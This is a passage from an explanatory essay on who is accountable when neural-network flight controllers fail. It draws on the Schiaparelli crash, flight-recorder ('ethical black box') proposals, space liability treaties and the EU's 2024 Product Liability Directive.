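All of this depends on the log surviving. Schiaparelli transmitted only 8,000 bits per second during its descent and stored other data on board to send later, but the crash destroyed that data. If a landing network had 14 inputs and three outputs at four bytes each, the link could have carried about 14 complete records a second if it carried nothing else. If the network ran 450 times a second, most of its commands would have been missing from the surviving log, and investigators could only have estimated the inputs between those records.

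### The comparison with human pilots

Defenders of opaque controllers often reply that human pilots are opaque too. Nobody can read a pilot's neurons, and people still let pilots fly.

This is largely right about explanation. Pilots can give reasons for what they did, but the reasons may be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave mistaken accounts of what had influenced their own choices. A pilot may also not survive to give any reasons. Almost half a century after Adams died, investigators were still debating whether he had been disoriented. They could not test whether he would have recovered with a different display, whereas they could run that kind of test on a network in an afternoon.

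The comparison between networks and pilots is weaker when it comes to predicting failures. People know a great deal about how pilots fail, because pilots have similar brains and aviation researchers have studied them for a century. Designers can plan for pilots who get tired, fixate on one instrument or mistake up for down in cloud. A network can fail in ways that no person would, as when the collision-avoidance networks turned an aircraft back into the path of an intruder. Copies of a network also all fail in the same way, unlike pilots, who differ from one another.

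The reply fails on accountability. A pilot has duties and knows them, can answer a board's questions and can lose a licence, so a pilot can be what Bovens calls the actor. A network can't be, so when it replaces a pilot, somebody else must take on the pilot's duties. If nobody has agreed to do so, the organisation has removed an accountable person without replacing them. The same would be true of a PD controller, which is fully interpretable but can't answer questions either.

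### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would keep a continuous, timestamped record of what the machine sensed and did, along with relevant information about its internal state and decisions. Investigators could then establish what happened without relying on the manufacturer's account.

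For a neural controller, a useful recorder would keep the raw sensor readings as well as the state estimate. A log of only the network's inputs would show an altitude of −3.6 km and the network responding to it, but not the gyroscope flag that caused the error. The recorder should also store the version of the weights in use and every intervention by a safety monitor.

Winfield and Jirotka also want such recorders to capture the reasons for a machine's decisions where possible. A rule-based controller can log which rule it applied, such as the one that forced Schiaparelli's software to accept the radar data. A G&CNet does not produce a comparable reason that could be logged. Its designers could add a second program to generate one, but this post-hoc explanation may not be faithful, and storing it in a crash-proof box would make it look more reliable than it is.

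Recovering the recorder can also be difficult. According to the Associated Press, search teams took two years to find flight 447's recorders, about 4,000 m down on the ocean floor. A recorder on Mars will not be retrieved, so a probe has to transmit the important part of its record before it crashes. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended choosing which measurements to transmit live for each phase of the flight.

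### What the law requires after each kind of loss

The legal consequences depend more on who suffers the loss than on what kind of controller caused it.

| Loss | Who can usually claim, and from whom | Does the claimant have to prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A spacecraft hits people or property on the ground, or an aircraft in flight | The victims' state, from the launching state | No |
| A spacecraft hits another state's spacecraft in space | The other state, from the launching state | Yes |
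| A partner's equipment is lost in a joint mission | Often nobody, because of a cross-waiver | Doesn't arise |
| A defective drone injures someone in the EU | The injured person, from the manufacturer | No, but normally a defect |

The first two rows come from the 1972 Liability Convention, an international treaty on damage caused by space objects. Liability for damage on the ground is absolute, so it applies whether or not anyone can explain the controller. In 1978 the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million.

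In space the claimant has to prove fault, which the Convention doesn't define. If a neural controller steered one satellite into another, the state that lost its satellite would struggle to prove fault from the network's weights. It could more easily show that people had been careless, for example by approving the network without testing it near other satellites. But the other side would hold most of the evidence, and the Convention doesn't give the claimant a clear right to see it.

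Partners in a joint mission commonly agree in advance not to sue one another. Under the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, the partner states waive claims for damage from station activities and extend the waiver to their contractors. If a learned controller had flown Astrobee into a European experiment, ESA would normally have had to bear the cost. The waiver doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or injury and death claims brought by the people harmed or their families. It is meant to encourage cooperation by sparing the partners expensive lawsuits and insurance.

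When no partner can sue over the loss of a science mission, no court examines it, and an inquiry board is often the only body that does. Even without a waiver, there may be no legal claim. A probe that misses its comet because of its own controller has injured no one and damaged no one else's property, and the Liability Convention has no rule for lost data or for the ten years scientists spent waiting for it. The agency could have a contractual claim against a supplier, but space contracts often limit those too. This makes the inquiry's access to evidence particularly important, because nobody else will be able to force the developers to explain themselves.

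The law can be equally unhelpful to the family of a test pilot. Since 1950, US Supreme Court precedent has barred members of the armed forces from suing the government for injuries arising from their service, so for an Air Force pilot like Adams, an accident board could matter more than a court.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals with opacity more directly. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Claimants normally have to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive makes the required proof easier in several ways.

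1. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the manufacturer to present it in an easily understandable form.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If proof is still excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.
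4. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that a claimant shouldn't have to explain how an AI system works in order to show that proof is too difficult. Suppose that a delivery drone with a neural controller dives into a cyclist, who shows that a defect probably caused the dive. The manufacturer then has to show that it didn't. A good log would help, for instance by proving that a gust exceeded the drone's stated limits. The directive doesn't forbid opaque controllers, but a manufacturer with neither a log nor an explanation will probably have to pay.

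The directive has a narrow scope for spaceflight. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and it doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so an agency can't use it to recover the value of a lost probe. An injured astronaut is a natural person, but the claim would be doubtful because a spacecraft that an agency commissions for itself may never have been placed on the market in the directive's sense. The directive matters much more for drones and air taxis. The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

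### What people can answer for without reading the weights

People can be held accountable for the loss of a craft controlled by a neural network even if nobody understands the network's weights. An inquiry could establish who approved the network, what test results they had seen, which conditions the training had left out, and who decided to fly without a backup. Investigators can find these facts in signed approvals, test reports and archived training data, if somebody kept them. The people who made the decisions can then try to justify them and face consequences if they fail, and victims can receive compensation.

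It is harder to decide whether the designers should have noticed the fault. The Schiaparelli board could criticize the design for lacking a check on altitude because a careful reviewer could have seen from the rules that the altitude might come out negative. If the controller had been a neural network, no reviewer could have seen this from its weights, and the board would have had to ask whether a careful team would have run the test that revealed the problem. There isn't yet much agreed practice for neural controllers to help a board judge that.

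Replacing readable rules with a neural network most weakens engineers' ability to show that a fault is gone. At the time of the inquiry, ESA was planning another Mars landing for 2020 with a guidance design largely inherited from Schiaparelli. Because people could read the old rules, the board could specify that the software should reject any negative altitude and any altitude that drops from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. Engineers could put the same checks around a network and retrain it, but they couldn't point to the part that had been wrong and show that they had corrected it. They would have to rely on thousands of new simulated flights, which would include only the conditions that somebody had thought of. Schiaparelli's engineers had also simulated its landing many times, but with a parachute that swung less than the real one.
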